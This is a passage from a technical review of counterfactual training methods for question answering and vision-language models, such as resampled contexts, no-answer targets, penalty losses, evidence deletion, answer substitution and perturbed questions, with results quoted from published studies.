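Teaching a model to refuse unanswerable questions is not a substitute for replacing the context. In the last row of the table, Ahmed and colleagues kept the right images and added questions that no image could answer, written from 36 templates. The model learned to recognise the wording, but it still answered 72.0% of questions about same-domain wrong images, and it answered more questions about black images than it had before training. They also tried LRV-Instruction, a published training set in which half the questions rest on a false premise about a valid image. After training on it, the model gave unsupported answers to 73.9% of all altered inputs. Context resampling prevents this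 reliance on wording because the same question appears once with an answer and once with a refusal.

### What target to set

The no-answer label gives the model an exact target, and learning to decline is useful in practice. The model must be able to output that label, as extractive models for SQuAD 2.0 can. Early visual models with a fixed list of answers could not. Models that generate free text can always decline, but they don't do so reliably without training for it. Miyai, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Unsolvable Problem Detection*, found that most vision-language models of the time, including GPT-4V, struggled to withhold an answer when the problem had no solution, for instance because the image and question did not match.

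Training can largely fix this in newer models, but it can also make a model decline more questions when the image is right. Ahmed and colleagues' full method first trains the component that passes image information to the language model, then trains on the four kinds of image. Across ten models, it reduced unsupported answers from 45.0–88.2% of altered inputs to 2.9–18.1%. With the right image, Qwen2.5-VL-7B declined 2.6% of questions before training and 3.5–25.0% afterwards, depending only on the random seed of the training run.

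Developers can adjust the balance between refusals and unsupported answers without retraining. Both refusal sentences begin with the same token, so changing that token's score makes refusals more or less likely. In one run, lowering the score cut refusals on correct images from 29.2% to 10.0% but raised unsupported answers from 6.0% to 10.3%.

Lowering the probability of the original answer is a weaker target than "no answer". It requires no new label and relies only on the replacement not supporting the original answer, which can be true even when the replacement does answer the question. If the question is "What colour is the shirt?" and the new image shows a blue shirt instead of a red one, "no answer" would be the wrong label, but lowering the probability of "red" would still be correct.

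Belinkov, Poliak and colleagues (2019), in *Don't Take the Premise for Granted*, derive this target for natural language inference. Write c for the premise, q for the hypothesis and y for the label. They would like to maximise the probability of the premise given the other two, because the hypothesis alone is no help with that. By Bayes' rule,

log p(c | y, q) = log p(y | c, q) + log p(c | q) − log p(y | q)

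They treat the middle term as constant, which leaves the usual objective minus a penalty for how well the hypothesis alone predicts the label. To estimate the penalty, they pair the hypothesis with random premises, keep the original label and reverse the training signal to the part of the model that processes the hypothesis. That part therefore learns to make the label harder to predict. They also replace the logarithm of an average with an average of logarithms. The inequality they give for this step is reversed, so they maximise an upper bound on their intended objective, which guarantees less than a lower bound would.

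Belinkov and colleagues trained on SNLI, an inference dataset built from image captions, and evaluated on twelve other test sets. Training with random premises improved accuracy on five of them, by as much as 31 points, and reduced it on the other seven. Accuracy on SNLI itself often fell by about nine points.

A third possible target is a flat distribution, in which every answer is equally likely. This has an advantage for yes/no questions, where pushing the probability of "yes" towards zero pushes "no" towards one and gives the model a new belief as unfounded as the old one. A flat target gives each answer a probability of one half. Over a list of 3,000 answers, however, it makes "giraffe" as likely as "red" in reply to a question about colour, which discards sensible knowledge about which answers fit the question. A model that writes freely has no fixed list of answers to spread the probability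 over. Neither Ahmed and colleagues nor Belinkov and colleagues tested a flat target, so these points rest on argument alone.

### A loss that penalises the old answer

Zhu, Mao and colleagues (2020), in *Overcoming Language Priors with Self-supervised Learning for Visual Question Answering*, applied the second kind of target to models that choose from a fixed list. For every question Q with image I and answer A, they drew a random image I′ from the same batch of 256 examples. They took the probability that the model gives to A as its confidence that the image belongs to the question. Standard training for such a yes/no judgement would add the penalty −log(1 − P(A | Q, I′)) for the wrong image. They found that minimising the probability itself was more stable, which gives

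loss = answer loss on (Q, I) + α · P(A | Q, I′)

The weight α sets how much unlearning the prior counts relative to answering correctly. Both forms of the penalty are lowest when P is zero, but their slopes differ. The slope with respect to the answer's raw score, before scores are converted to probabilities, is P for the logarithmic form and P(1 − P) for the simpler one. At P = 0.99, these are 0.99 and about 0.01. The simpler penalty is gentler, but it barely corrects the model when P is close to 1.

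The following numbers are invented to show how the loss works. The question is "What colour is the banana?", the answer is "yellow", and the wrong image shows an empty street. The answer loss is −ln P(yellow | Q, I), and α is 1.2, the value Zhu and colleagues used with this type of answer loss.

| Model | P(yellow), right image | P(yellow), wrong image | Answer loss | α · P | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
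| Before unlearning the prior | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.105 | 1.020 | 1.125 |
| After unlearning the prior | 0.88 | 0.05 | 0.128 | 0.060 | 0.188 |
| "Yellow" suppressed everywhere | 0.30 | 0.05 | 1.204 | 0.060 | 1.264 |

Unlearning the prior lowers the loss only if the model still answers "yellow" when shown the banana. The last model, which has only become less likely to answer "yellow", has a higher loss than the first.

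This protection disappears if α is large. A model that cannot tell the two images apart gives "yellow" the same probability p for both. Its loss is −ln p + αp, which is lowest at p = 1/α. With α = 1.2, the best p is 0.83, but with α = 3 it falls to 0.33, even for the real banana. A large α therefore trains the model to lower the probability of a common answer whether or not the image supports it. Zhu and colleagues used α = 3 in their main experiments, but their answer loss adds up terms for all candidate answers, so the figure of 0.33 does not carry over. They report that large values could make training collapse after several epochs (passes through the data).

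Training used the answer loss alone for 12 epochs and then the combined loss for 20. The order makes sense because an untrained model spreads its probability over thousands of answers, so P(A | Q, I′) is close to zero and there is no prior to unlearn.

Zhu and colleagues tested the method on VQA-CP v2, a version of VQA v2 in which the usual answers to each type of question differ between the training and test sets. Accuracy averaged 57.59% over ten runs, compared with 49.50% for the best earlier method, which relied on human explanations. The same model trained without the penalty, which is a fairer comparison, scored 41.53%.

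| Question type | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | 43.45 | 86.53 |
| Number | 13.64 | 29.87 |
| Other | 48.18 | 50.03 |

The gain on open-ended questions was under two points. The gain on yes/no questions was large, but it is weak evidence that the model uses the image. Making the usual training answer less likely makes the other answer more likely, and the other answer is more often correct in this test set.

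Teney, Kafle and colleagues (2020), in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*, presented nearly the same loss earlier that year as a deliberately simple baseline, with λ as the weight. They also set aside 8,000 training examples to measure how much the penalty reduced performance on data with the original answer frequencies.

| Weight λ | Accuracy on held-out training data (%) | Accuracy on VQA-CP test (%) |
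|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64.73 | 38.82 |
| 5 | 59.28 | 51.15 |
| 12 | 54.24 | 55.37 |

At λ = 12, the model gained 16.6 points on one set and lost 10.5 on the other. Zhu and colleagues report no such loss, and their accuracy on VQA v2 rose slightly, from 63.48 to 63.73%. For that test, however, they retrained the model on VQA v2, whose answers are more evenly balanced. When Teney and colleagues also retrained on VQA v2, with λ = 12, accuracy fell by only 2.7 points, so testing a retrained model misses most of the loss. It is therefore better to choose the weight by testing the same trained model on both kinds of data.

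### How many examples to add

Every added pair labeled no-answer makes that label more common. Elazar and colleagues note that their procedure enlarges a balanced three-label dataset by 66%. If each label starts with 100 examples, the procedure adds 200 neutral ones, raising their share from 33% to 60% (300 of 500). The share of unanswerable questions in SQuAD 2.0 would likewise rise from roughly a third to about 60%. A model can lower its loss a little by predicting a more common label whenever it is unsure, so it may start declining questions it could have answered.

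One remedy is to resample only some of the examples. Another is to swap contexts instead of adding pairs, as Belinkov and colleagues did, which keeps the total number of examples fixed. The penalty used by Zhu and colleagues avoids the usual form of the problem because, although they made one wrong pair for each real one, the wrong pairs have no label whose frequency could rise.

Ahmed and colleagues tried different mixtures. Doubling the share of right images reduced refusals on right images from 22.2 to 15.0% and raised unsupported answers from 6.1 to 7.7%, as label frequencies would suggest. Doubling the share of wrong images reduced refusals to 8.4%, although label frequencies would suggest an increase. Chance may explain both results. Across repeats of the original mixture with other random seeds, refusals on right images ranged from 2.6 to 25.0%, so a single run of each mixture is not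 enough to choose between them.

### Effects on text models

Elazar and colleagues tried their procedure on MNLI, the dataset on which models had been least attentive. They fine-tuned T5-large on the enlarged training set. For GPT-3, they added altered pairs to the demonstrations in the prompt instead of fine-tuning.

| Model | Examples | Accuracy (%) | Attentiveness (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5-large | original training set | 89.3 | 71.5 |
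| T5-large | with resampled premises | 89.3 | 99.7 |
| GPT-3 | balanced demonstrations | 77.4 | 66.2 |
| GPT-3 | half neutral, none altered | 78.1 | 69.3 |
| GPT-3 | with resampled premises | 66.4 | 76.7 |

T5-large became almost perfectly attentive without losing accuracy. But the same random procedure produced both the test pairs and the new training pairs, so the model may have learned only to treat low word overlap as a sign of "neutral". It could then still rely on the hypothesis whenever the premise looks related.

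The half-neutral row is a control. Adding altered pairs to the prompt also adds neutral labels, and GPT-3 might answer "neutral" more often just because that label appears more often in the prompt. Elazar and colleagues therefore wrote a prompt with slightly more demonstrations, all real pairs and half of them neutral. Attentiveness rose by 3.1 points, compared with 10.5 for the altered pairs, so the shift in labels accounts for perhaps a third of the effect. The share could be larger, because full resampling would make 60% of the demonstrations neutral, not 50%. The starting figure for attentiveness is also uncertain, since the results given earlier put it at 62.0%.

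The control did not lower accuracy, so the 11-point fall must have another cause. Perhaps the altered pairs were misleading examples of "neutral" for GPT-3. The two sentences in a neutral MNLI pair are usually about the same subject, while those in the altered pairs are unrelated. T5-large was trained on many thousands of pairs of both kinds, whereas GPT-3 had only a handful.

### How often random pairs are really unrelated

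Zhu and colleagues did not inspect their pairs, reasoning that a random image from a very large set would almost never fit the question. *QIRL* (2025), which presents a later method for the same problem, warns that a random image may still be relevant. The full results of the hand checks by Elazar and colleagues show that whether a random replacement is unrelated depends on the data.

| Dataset | Validity rate (%) |
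|---|---|
| MNLI, WANLI, RTE, QQP, PAWS, DuoRC | 100 |
| SQuAD 2.0, NewsQA | 98 |
| NLVR2 | 96 |
| VQA v2 | 92 |
| SNLI | about 70 |

SQuAD questions usually mention particular people, places or events, so a random passage rarely answers them. Questions about images are often more general, and if the answer to a yes/no question is "no", it is often still "no" after the context is replaced. Penalizing the original answer then trains the model to be wrong.

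The 92% for VQA v2 also applies to only one kind of target, because Elazar and colleagues asked whether the old answer had become incorrect, not whether the question had become unanswerable. "What color are this person's shoes?" can be answered for almost any picture of a person with visible feet. The share of pairs for which "no answer" is correct must therefore be lower than 92%, perhaps much lower.

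SNLI fails for a related reason. Its premises are image captions, which often feature the same few characters, such as a man, a woman or some people. Its labels follow the convention that two sentences refer to the same person or thing wherever that is reasonably possible. One random pair joined a man pointing at a drawing on a chalkboard with a person in a hat walking over rough ground. Under the convention, these are the same person doing incompatible things, so the correct label is "contradiction", not "neutral". About three in ten labels were wrong, so Elazar and colleagues dropped the dataset.

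Choosing replacements from the same domain can produce few bad pairs. Ahmed and colleagues searched 3,000 same-domain training pairs for those with matching answers and near-identical questions or images, and found only two. The search compared answers as text, so it would miss a wrong image that answers the question in different words.

### Checking fifty pairs by hand

A check of this kind takes an hour or two and should come before training.

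1. Generate the altered examples with the final code, including any filters, and draw 50 at random. If some have a new question and others a new context, draw 50 of each.
2. Hide the original answer and the assigned target. Read the question with its new context and write down the answer, or "none".
3. Reveal the original answer and record whether it is still correct. For a penalty on the old answer, a pair is valid if the old answer is now wrong. For the no-answer label, it is valid only if step 2 gave "none".
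4. Calculate the validity rate and allow for the small sample. At 95% confidence, 50 valid pairs out of 50 are compatible with a true rate as low as 93%, and 49 with one as low as 90%. A count of 35, as for SNLI, puts the true rate between 56 and 81%.
5. Sort the failures by type of question. If most are yes/no questions or questions that fit almost any context, leave those out of the resampling.
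6. After any such change, draw 50 new pairs, because the old ones shaped the filter and would make it look better than it is.

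## Removing or editing the evidence inside the context

A model can reject most random contexts because they share no words with the question. Harder training examples keep most of the original context and change only the evidence, the part that determines the answer. Developers can delete some of the evidence or replace the answer within it. They can also start from a real passage that resembles the original but supports a different answer.

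### Disconnected reasoning

Deletion is most useful for questions that require more than one fact. HotpotQA, a 2018 dataset of about 113,000 such questions, usually supplies ten paragraphs per question, two of which contain the supporting facts. *Is Multihop QA in DIRE Condition?* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) discusses a question about which country became independent when the Cold War started. One supporting fact is that the Cold War started in 1947, and the other is that India became independent that year. A model that connects the facts uses the year in the first to find the second. But if the context mentions only one country's independence, a model can answer "India" without using the first fact.

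Trivedi and colleagues call this disconnected reasoning. The model reaches the right output by trivially combining results from separate subsets of the facts, none of which contains all the supporting facts. This is a spurious interaction, because the model uses the question and the context together. Context resampling would not expose it, since an unrelated context is unlikely to mention a newly independent country.

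### Dropping each fact in turn

To measure disconnected reasoning on a question with two supporting facts, Trivedi and colleagues use the following probe:

1. Remove the first supporting fact from the context, then record the model's answer and its confidence.
2. Restore that fact, remove the second one, and record the answer and confidence again.
3. Keep whichever answer has the higher confidence.
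4. If it is correct, count the question as one the model can answer by disconnected reasoning.

The model never has both facts at once. With F1, each question's score is the lower of the model's normal score and its score in step 4, so a lucky answer to a question the model usually gets wrong adds nothing. There are 2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1 ways to split n supporting facts into two groups, and success on any of them counts. If a model also lists the supporting facts, the probe merges the two lists.

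XLNet, a language model from 2019, scored 71.9 F1 on HotpotQA. By the probe's estimate, 54.4 of those points came from disconnected reasoning, and XLNet may have scored the other 17.5 by connecting facts. An older recurrent network scored 60.2 in total but gained roughly as many points by connecting facts, so most of XLNet's advantage came from better disconnected reasoning.

Removing a paragraph could make a context out-of-distribution, so Trivedi and colleagues also tested the models after briefly fine-tuning them on 1% or 5% of the probe data. This hardly changed the results. A model may also have learned the missing fact in training. Trivedi and colleagues acknowledge that the probe would unfairly penalise such a model even if it connected the facts correctly. This matters much more for current models, which can give the Cold War's start date without a paragraph that states it.

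They also built a version of XLNet that processes one paragraph at a time and so cannot connect facts across paragraphs. It scored 67.4 F1, only 4.5 points below the full model. Training on HotpotQA therefore rewards a model only slightly for connecting facts.

### Training on contexts with a fact missing

Trivedi and colleagues turned the same deletions into training data. Each question appears with three contexts:

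| Paragraph removed | Target |
|---|---|
| Start of the Cold War | insufficient |
| India's independence | insufficient |
| An irrelevant paragraph | sufficient, "India", both supporting facts |

"Insufficient" serves as a no-answer label. The first context still contains India's independence, so a model that looks only for a newly independent country will wrongly treat it as sufficient. Removing an irrelevant paragraph from the third context gives all three the same number of paragraphs, so a model can't use the count to guess the label. Trivedi and colleagues dropped half of the insufficient contexts during training to balance the labels. In testing, a model scores zero on a question unless it labels all three contexts correctly.

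To see how well a model could do without connecting facts, they trained XLNet on the probe versions of the original and transformed datasets. Its answer F1 was 59.8 on the original data and 40.7 on the transformed data. The 19-point drop shows that disconnected reasoning works less well on the transformed dataset. It does not show that a model trained on the transformed data uses fewer shortcuts on ordinary HotpotQA questions. Testing that would require running the original probe on that model.

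Scoring three contexts together is stricter, but that does not seem to be why the transformed task is harder. Trivedi and colleagues applied the same kind of scoring to three copies of each original example, each missing a different irrelevant paragraph, and XLNet's results barely changed.

A score of 40.7 is still high. A model can often judge sufficiency by checking for each fact separately. For instance, it can answer "insufficient" whenever no paragraph mentions the Cold War. The task is harder if the context contains something that resembles the missing fact. In the example, another sentence says that a different war started in 1950. A model that doesn't compare dates may accept this as the second fact, even though India did not become independent that year.

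The "insufficient" labels are also less reliable than they first appear. Crowd workers checked one irrelevant paragraph for each of 115 questions and found two (1.7%) that could replace a supporting fact. One question asks whether Greg Costikyan and John Dolmayan have the same profession. The article on Dolmayan's band identifies him as a drummer, so it can replace his own article. But each context has eight irrelevant paragraphs. If each has a 1.7% chance of replacing a supporting fact, about 13% of questions have at least one such paragraph, and for those questions at least one of the two "insufficient" labels is wrong.

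An earlier method, from 2019, keeps the supporting facts and adds invented documents that make the shortcut lead to a wrong answer. For the Cold War question, such a document might describe another country's independence in a different year. The edit preserves the answer, so the target is still "India". Trivedi and colleagues compared this method with deletion by training XLNet on probe versions of each dataset and scoring answers and supporting sentences together. XLNet reached 47 F1 with the invented documents, 36 with the deletions and 33 with both. Deletion therefore left less room for disconnected reasoning than the invented documents did, and combining the methods reduced it a little further.

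### Finding the evidence from the model's confidence

Deleting evidence requires knowing where it is, and few datasets mark it. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2021), in *Robustifying Multi-hop Question Answering through Pseudo-Evidentiality Training*, infer it from changes in a model's confidence. Let D be the passage, Q the question and A the answer. The selected evidence E starts as the sentence that contains the answer. For every other sentence s, they calculate

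P(A | Q, E + s) − P(A | Q, D without E and s)

The first term is high if the selected sentences are enough for the model to give the answer. The second is low if the model cannot give it from the rest of the passage. In each round, they add to E the sentence with the largest difference, stopping when the difference becomes negative or after five rounds.

On the training set, the procedure selected 87% of the sentences that people had marked as evidence, and 61% of the sentences it selected were marked as evidence. A model that uses shortcuts will identify evidence less well, because removing a fact it ignores doesn't change its confidence. When Lee and colleagues applied the procedure to a model trained on single paragraphs, it found only 64% of the evidence. The method also relies on human labels, since it uses HotpotQA's record of which two paragraphs are relevant.

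The counterfactual inputs keep the answer but lack some of the evidence. Each is either the answer sentence alone, the answer sentence with irrelevant paragraphs, or one relevant paragraph with an irrelevant one. Lee and colleagues tried a flat target for these inputs, but argue that it can also make the model less confident when the evidence is complete. Their preferred method trains a second output layer to answer from incomplete evidence and pushes the main layer's predictions away from the second layer's.

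| Training | F1, all questions | F1, challenge set |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 70.21 | 44.57 |
| Flat target | 69.64 | 42.54 |
| No complete-evidence examples | 68.51 | 40.78 |
| No complete- or incomplete-evidence examples | 66.42 | 40.75 |

The challenge set contains the 1,653 questions on which a single-paragraph model scored zero. The last two rows show that incomplete-evidence examples alone raised F1 by about two points on all questions but by only 0.03 on the challenge set. Nearly all of the gain on the challenge set also required examples with the selected evidence. No run leaves out only the incomplete examples, so it is unclear whether the contrast between the two kinds of examples helped or whether concise evidence was enough.

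More encouragingly, the model trained by Lee and colleagues scored 32.6 F1 when given one paragraph at a time, compared with 68.7 for the model trained on single paragraphs. Their training had evidently made it much less likely to answer from one paragraph.

### Subtracting the shortcut's effect

Guo, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Multihop QA*, keep the original targets and change how the model's scores enter the loss. For each paragraph s, let c be the other paragraphs. The network F scores this input and two altered versions. In one, paragraphs from the same batch replace c, giving c\*. In the other, random changes to about 15% of the tokens in s give s\*. During training, the combined score is

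F(q, s, c) + F(q, s, c\*) + F(q, s\*, c) − C

where C is a learned constant that stands for the model's guess without any connection between s and c. At test time, only F(q, s, c) − C remains. The two altered inputs should account for whatever the model can predict from one part of the context, leaving the first term to learn from the connection.

The formula probably does not achieve this separation. The same network produces all three scores, and the loss rewards a correct answer in their sum, so nothing directly penalises the network for finding the answer in s alone. The subtraction also seems to contribute little to answer prediction. In one experiment, Guo and colleagues set C to the same number at every position, so it could not affect which position scored highest. BERT's probe score for answers was then 45.9, compared with 45.5 when C could vary by position.

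They applied the method to four models, including DFGN and HGN, which represent links between pieces of text as a graph. The table gives answer F1 on HotpotQA and on Trivedi and colleagues' probe. Lower scores are better on the probe.

| Model | HotpotQA, before | HotpotQA, after | Probe, before | Probe, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 74.2 | 74.0 | 47.5 | 45.5 |
| XLNet | 76.2 | 75.9 | 50.3 | 49.8 |
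| DFGN | 71.7 | 73.3 | 44.5 | 48.3 |
| HGN | 73.3 | 70.9 | 47.0 | 41.1 |

The probe score, where lower is better, hardly changed for XLNet and rose for DFGN. HGN improved most on the probe but lost 2.4 points on the original questions. The method helped more with BERT's choice of supporting sentences, lowering the probe score from 64.1 to 54.6.

Training BERT with only one kind of altered input raised its probe score for answers, to 50.2 with replaced paragraphs and 48.8 with changed tokens. Guo and colleagues suggest that a model can switch to another shortcut when only one is blocked. Differences of one to three points could also be due to chance.

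*CausalBridgeQA* (Jiang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) has a similar aim. Its abstract describes extracting causal relationships from the context, turning them into questions for the answering system, and adding knowledge for questions the system often gets wrong, but none of these steps removes or edits evidence. The publisher's press notice, *Bridging logical gaps* (Higher Education Press), describes a "bidirectional causal intervention mechanism" that removes biases from supporting facts, which the abstract does not mention.

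The press notice cites better identification of supporting facts on HotpotQA as proof that the method works. This is weak evidence, because Trivedi and colleagues trained XLNet to identify the supporting paragraphs without connecting them, and it reached 91.2 F1.

### Replacing the answer in the passage

Unlike deletion, which teaches a model when to withhold an answer, substitution teaches it to give a different one. *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues, 2021) introduced a simple way to do this for answers that are named entities, which here include people, places, organisations, dates and numbers. A program finds the answer, replaces it with another entity throughout the passage, and makes the new entity the target answer. For example, "Ukraine borders with seven countries" becomes "Brazil borders with seven countries", and the answer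 to a question about which country borders Belarus and Romania becomes "Brazil".

Almost every other word stays the same, so low word overlap cannot give the change away. A model that answers from memory will still reply "Ukraine". Longpre and colleagues measure this with the memorisation ratio

M = p(original) / [p(original) + p(substitute)]

where each p is the share of examples on which the model gives that answer. If a model gives the original answer 20% of the time, the substitute 60% and something else 20%, M is 20/80, or 25%.

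The replacement should normally be the same type as the original answer. When Longpre and colleagues replaced numerical answers with text, the model gave the original answer at least 83% of the time. A person's name is an implausible answer to a "when" question, so the model may have kept the date because the edited passage made no sense. Memorisation was much lower for questions whose answers did not appear in the training data.

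The memorisation ratio can also be low without any substitution during training. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) tested a model trained to read several retrieved passages at once and found a ratio below 3.6% on Natural Questions, a dataset of questions that people typed into Google. The ratio is therefore worth measuring before adding substitutions.

### Combining substitution with missing contexts

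In *DisentQA*, Aharoni, Neeman and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned T5-11B on 85,540 examples from Natural Questions to test substitution together with empty and random contexts, for which the target is "unanswerable". They could substitute the answer in 30,653 of the examples, and they paired every question with both an empty and a random context. Some of the models gave two answers, one from the passage and one from memory. The table covers the answer from the passage on a test set of 1,365 questions.

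| Output | Contexts added to the originals in training | Original passage | Substituted passage | Empty context | Random context |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | none | 79.34 | 66.81 | – | – |
| One answer | substituted | 80.73 | 79.63 | – | – |
| One answer | empty and random | 80.81 | 69.30 | 100.00 | 27.69 |
| One answer | all three | 78.32 | 84.98 | 100.00 | 99.34 |
| Two answers | substituted | 80.37 | 76.92 | – | – |
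| Two answers | empty and random | 80.22 | 64.62 | 100.00 | 35.60 |
| Two answers | all three | 78.10 | 84.91 | 100.00 | 99.49 |

Substitution raised the one-answer model's accuracy on substituted passages from 66.81% to 79.63%, and adding empty and random contexts raised it to 84.98%.

The results for random contexts are much more surprising. The one-answer model recognised only 27.69% of them as unanswerable, even though its training data included 85,540 random contexts labelled that way. When the training data also included substituted passages, the figure rose to 99.34%. The paper also reports 27.69% as the accuracy of a model that answers without a passage, so one of the two figures could be a copying error. The pattern holds without that figure, since the two-answer model improved from 35.60% to 99.49%, and from 63.81% to 98.61% in the smaller T5-Large.

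Aharoni and colleagues describe the kinds of training data as complementary but do not explain why substitution has such a large effect. They analysed errors only for the two-answer model trained without substitutions. Whenever this model failed to label a random context as unanswerable, its two answers were identical, and they conclude that it often copied the remembered answer. In 176 of 879 errors, it instead took an answer from the random passage. The analysis does not explain why training on random contexts failed to prevent these errors, when similar training made T5-large almost perfectly attentive in the experiment by Elazar and colleagues described earlier.

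One possible reason is that, without substitutions, the target for a question is always its usual answer or "unanswerable", so a model can recall the answer and decide only whether to withhold it. Substitution makes the recalled answer wrong, so the model has to search the passage and has a clear reason to decline when it finds no answer there. Another possible reason is that Aharoni and colleagues kept the version of each model that did best on original passages, which may have favoured versions that rarely declined. There is no direct evidence for either explanation.

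Accuracy on substituted passages probably overstates how well the models read. After training on all the data, the one-answer model scored 84.98% on substituted passages but 78.32% on the originals, with the same questions. Without table-only passages, the figures were 95.77% and 87.50%. Aharoni and colleagues suggest that the model may detect that the edited text is unnatural. If "Brazil" appears among Poland, Slovakia and Belarus, a model can find the answer by looking for the odd entity. The same program made the training and test substitutions, so a model could learn this trick in training and use it in the test.

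The small loss on original passages is partly an artefact of scoring. Aharoni and colleagues examined 73 questions on which the two-answer model trained on all the data was marked wrong and the model trained only on original passages was marked right. In 14 cases the two-answer model's answer was correct but worded differently from the reference, and in 6 more it was another valid answer. Only 8 errors came from replying "unanswerable" when the passage contained the answer.

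Substitution works only for questions that have an entity to replace, which excludes yes/no questions and most questions that ask for an explanation. It also trains the model to repeat false statements. The two-answer format partly fixes the second problem, because the model can give "Brazil" as the answer from the passage and "Ukraine" as the answer from memory. With substituted passages, the full model's answer from memory matched the original answer 44.69% of the time. This fell to 12.72% for questions whose answers did not appear in the training data, so much of this "memory" came from fine-tuning.

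### Retrieved near-misses

Real text avoids both unnatural edits and false statements. *Retrieval-guided Counterfactual Generation for QA* begins with a search system's mistakes. The method, called retrieve-generate-filter, has three steps:

1. A system searches Wikipedia with the original question and returns passages with candidate answers. The method keeps those whose answer differs from the correct one.
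2. A language model writes new questions that the retained answers would answer correctly.
3. Six question answering models attempt each new question, and the method discards it unless at least five give the intended answer. Of the remaining new questions, it keeps the one that differs from the original by the fewest words.

For example, retrieval for the question "Who is the captain of the Richmond Football Club?" returns a passage about an earlier captain, Jeff Hogg, and the generated question is "Who captained the team in 1994?" The question, passage and answer have all changed, so this isn't a counterfactual input in the narrow sense, where only one part changes. The pair is still useful for training because a model that matches only "Richmond" and "captain" cannot answer both questions correctly.

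The researchers also generated questions from random Wikipedia passages and from the original passages, to test whether near-misses are a better source of questions. Each method doubled the 90,000 training examples from Natural Questions. The table gives the percentage of answers that exactly matched the reference answer.

| Added examples | Natural Questions | SQuAD | HotpotQA | BioASQ (biomedical) | Adversarial QA |
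|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.91 | 80.26 | 50.57 | 35.90 | 27.00 |
| Original passages | 70.80 | 67.71 | 42.69 | 30.63 | 19.40 |
| Random passages | 71.06 | 74.31 | 45.52 | 32.58 | 23.30 |
| Near-misses | 70.22 | 79.87 | 53.36 | 42.89 | 28.90 |

Near-misses improved accuracy by seven points on biomedical questions and by two on Adversarial QA, a dataset of questions people wrote to defeat a model. Near-misses did not help on Natural Questions or SQuAD. Random and original passages made results worse on every dataset except Natural Questions.

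The methods differ in how they choose the answer as well as in the passage. In the near-miss examples, the answer came from a system's attempt to answer the original question, while in the others a language model picked an answer without being given any question. The experiment therefore supports the whole procedure but does not isolate the benefit of a related passage.

In a hand check of 100 generated examples, about 25% were still wrong after filtering, for instance because the passage did not answer the new question. Random pairing produces a much higher share of valid examples on most text datasets. The gains suggest that relevance can make up for a good deal of noise, at least when the errors do not all lead the model to the same wrong rule.

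Near-misses could also be paired with the original question and labeled as having no answer. They would resemble a text about Luther that omits his degree more closely than a random passage would. But a search system chose them because they seemed to answer the question, and some of them do. An answer that differs from the reference can still be correct, so these pairs would need a more careful hand check than random ones.

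### Hypothetical questions about tables

Tables make direct editing harder because their entries depend on one another. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Hypothetical Training for Robust Machine Reading Comprehension of Tabular Context*, give this example:

| Year | Revenue ($) | Cost ($) | Net profit ($) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 37,566 | 6,240 | 31,326 |
| 2019 | 34,298 | 4,550 | 29,748 |

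Net profit was larger in 2018 than in 2019. Raising the 2019 revenue to $38,298 should raise that year's profit to $33,748 and change the answer to 2019. If an editor changes only the revenue, the profit column still supports 2018, and the new label of 2019 is wrong.

Li and colleagues tested how much such errors matter. They added 220 inconsistently edited tables to the training data and measured F1 on a stress test, in which people had edited tables to change the correct answer. F1 fell from 38.5 to 31.1 on questions that compare sums and from 40.2 to 37.3 on the others.

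Their alternative changes the question instead of the table. One question asks which year's profit would be higher if 2019 revenue were $38,298, and the answer is 2019. A second question sets the revenue at $30,000, which leaves the original answer of 2018 unchanged. The two questions differ only in that number, so the model has to work out what it implies.

Li and colleagues also use the pair to adjust how the model handles the original question. Let X be the model's internal representation of the original question and table, X₁ the representation with the assumption that leaves the answer at 2018, and X₂ the one with the assumption that changes it to 2019. The gradient g is the direction in which a small change to X would most increase the score for 2019. The additional loss is

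1 − cos(g, X₂ − X₁)

When the two directions match, their cosine is 1 and the loss is zero. The loss therefore trains the model to align the change that makes 2019 more likely with the difference between the two assumptions. A second term does the same in reverse, from 2019 back to 2018. Li and colleagues chose the cosine because a model could increase an ordinary dot product by making the gradient larger without changing its direction.

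| Training | F1, stress test | F1, MultiHiertt |
|---|---|---|
| Original questions | 40.0 | 12.8 |
| With both kinds of hypothetical question | 43.4 | 15.7 |
| With the gradient terms as well | 46.0 | 18.5 |

MultiHiertt is a separate dataset of questions about text and tables. On both tests, about half of the improvement, or slightly more, came from adding the hypothetical questions, which requires no change to the loss. Writing these questions takes less work than producing consistent tables. Li and colleagues lacked the resources to build a full set of edited tables for comparison, so it is unknown whether hypothetical questions work as well as correctly edited tables.

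## Perturbing tokens in the question or the context

A program can change single words without the people or templates needed to write consistent tables and hypothetical questions, and this works even when the answer is not a named entity. The program has to choose which token (a word or word piece) to change, what to replace it with, and what training target to give the changed example.

### Six ways to change a word

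*Undersensitivity in Neural Reading Comprehension* (Welbl, Minervini and colleagues, 2020) uses the question "Who patronized the monks in Italy?" as an example. Suppose the passage says that Robert Guiscard supported monks who had fled to southern Italy. The table shows six changes to "Italy". The Las Vegas version comes from the paper, and the other five are illustrations.

| Operation | Edited question | What it adds | How natural it is |
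|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Who patronized the monks in? | nothing | ungrammatical |
| Mask symbol | Who patronized the monks in ▢? | a sign that a word is missing | never found in real questions |
| Uniformly random token | Who patronized the monks in seventeen? | an arbitrary word or fragment | usually nonsense |
| Same part of speech | Who patronized the monks in Roger? | another noun | grammatical, often senseless |
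| Entity of the same type | Who patronized the monks in Las Vegas? | a different place | reads like a real question |
| Sample from a masked language model | Who patronized the monks in France? | a word that fits the sentence | usually the most natural |

Every version removes the information that the monks were in Italy. Deletion makes the question less specific but not false. "Robert Guiscard" is still the right answer if the passage mentions only one patron, but the question becomes ambiguous if it mentions several.

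Replacing the same word with a mask symbol keeps its position, so the model can detect where something is missing. But if the symbol always appears with a no-answer label in training, the model can learn to refuse whenever the symbol is present, just as the model trained by Ahmed and colleagues learned to decline black images.

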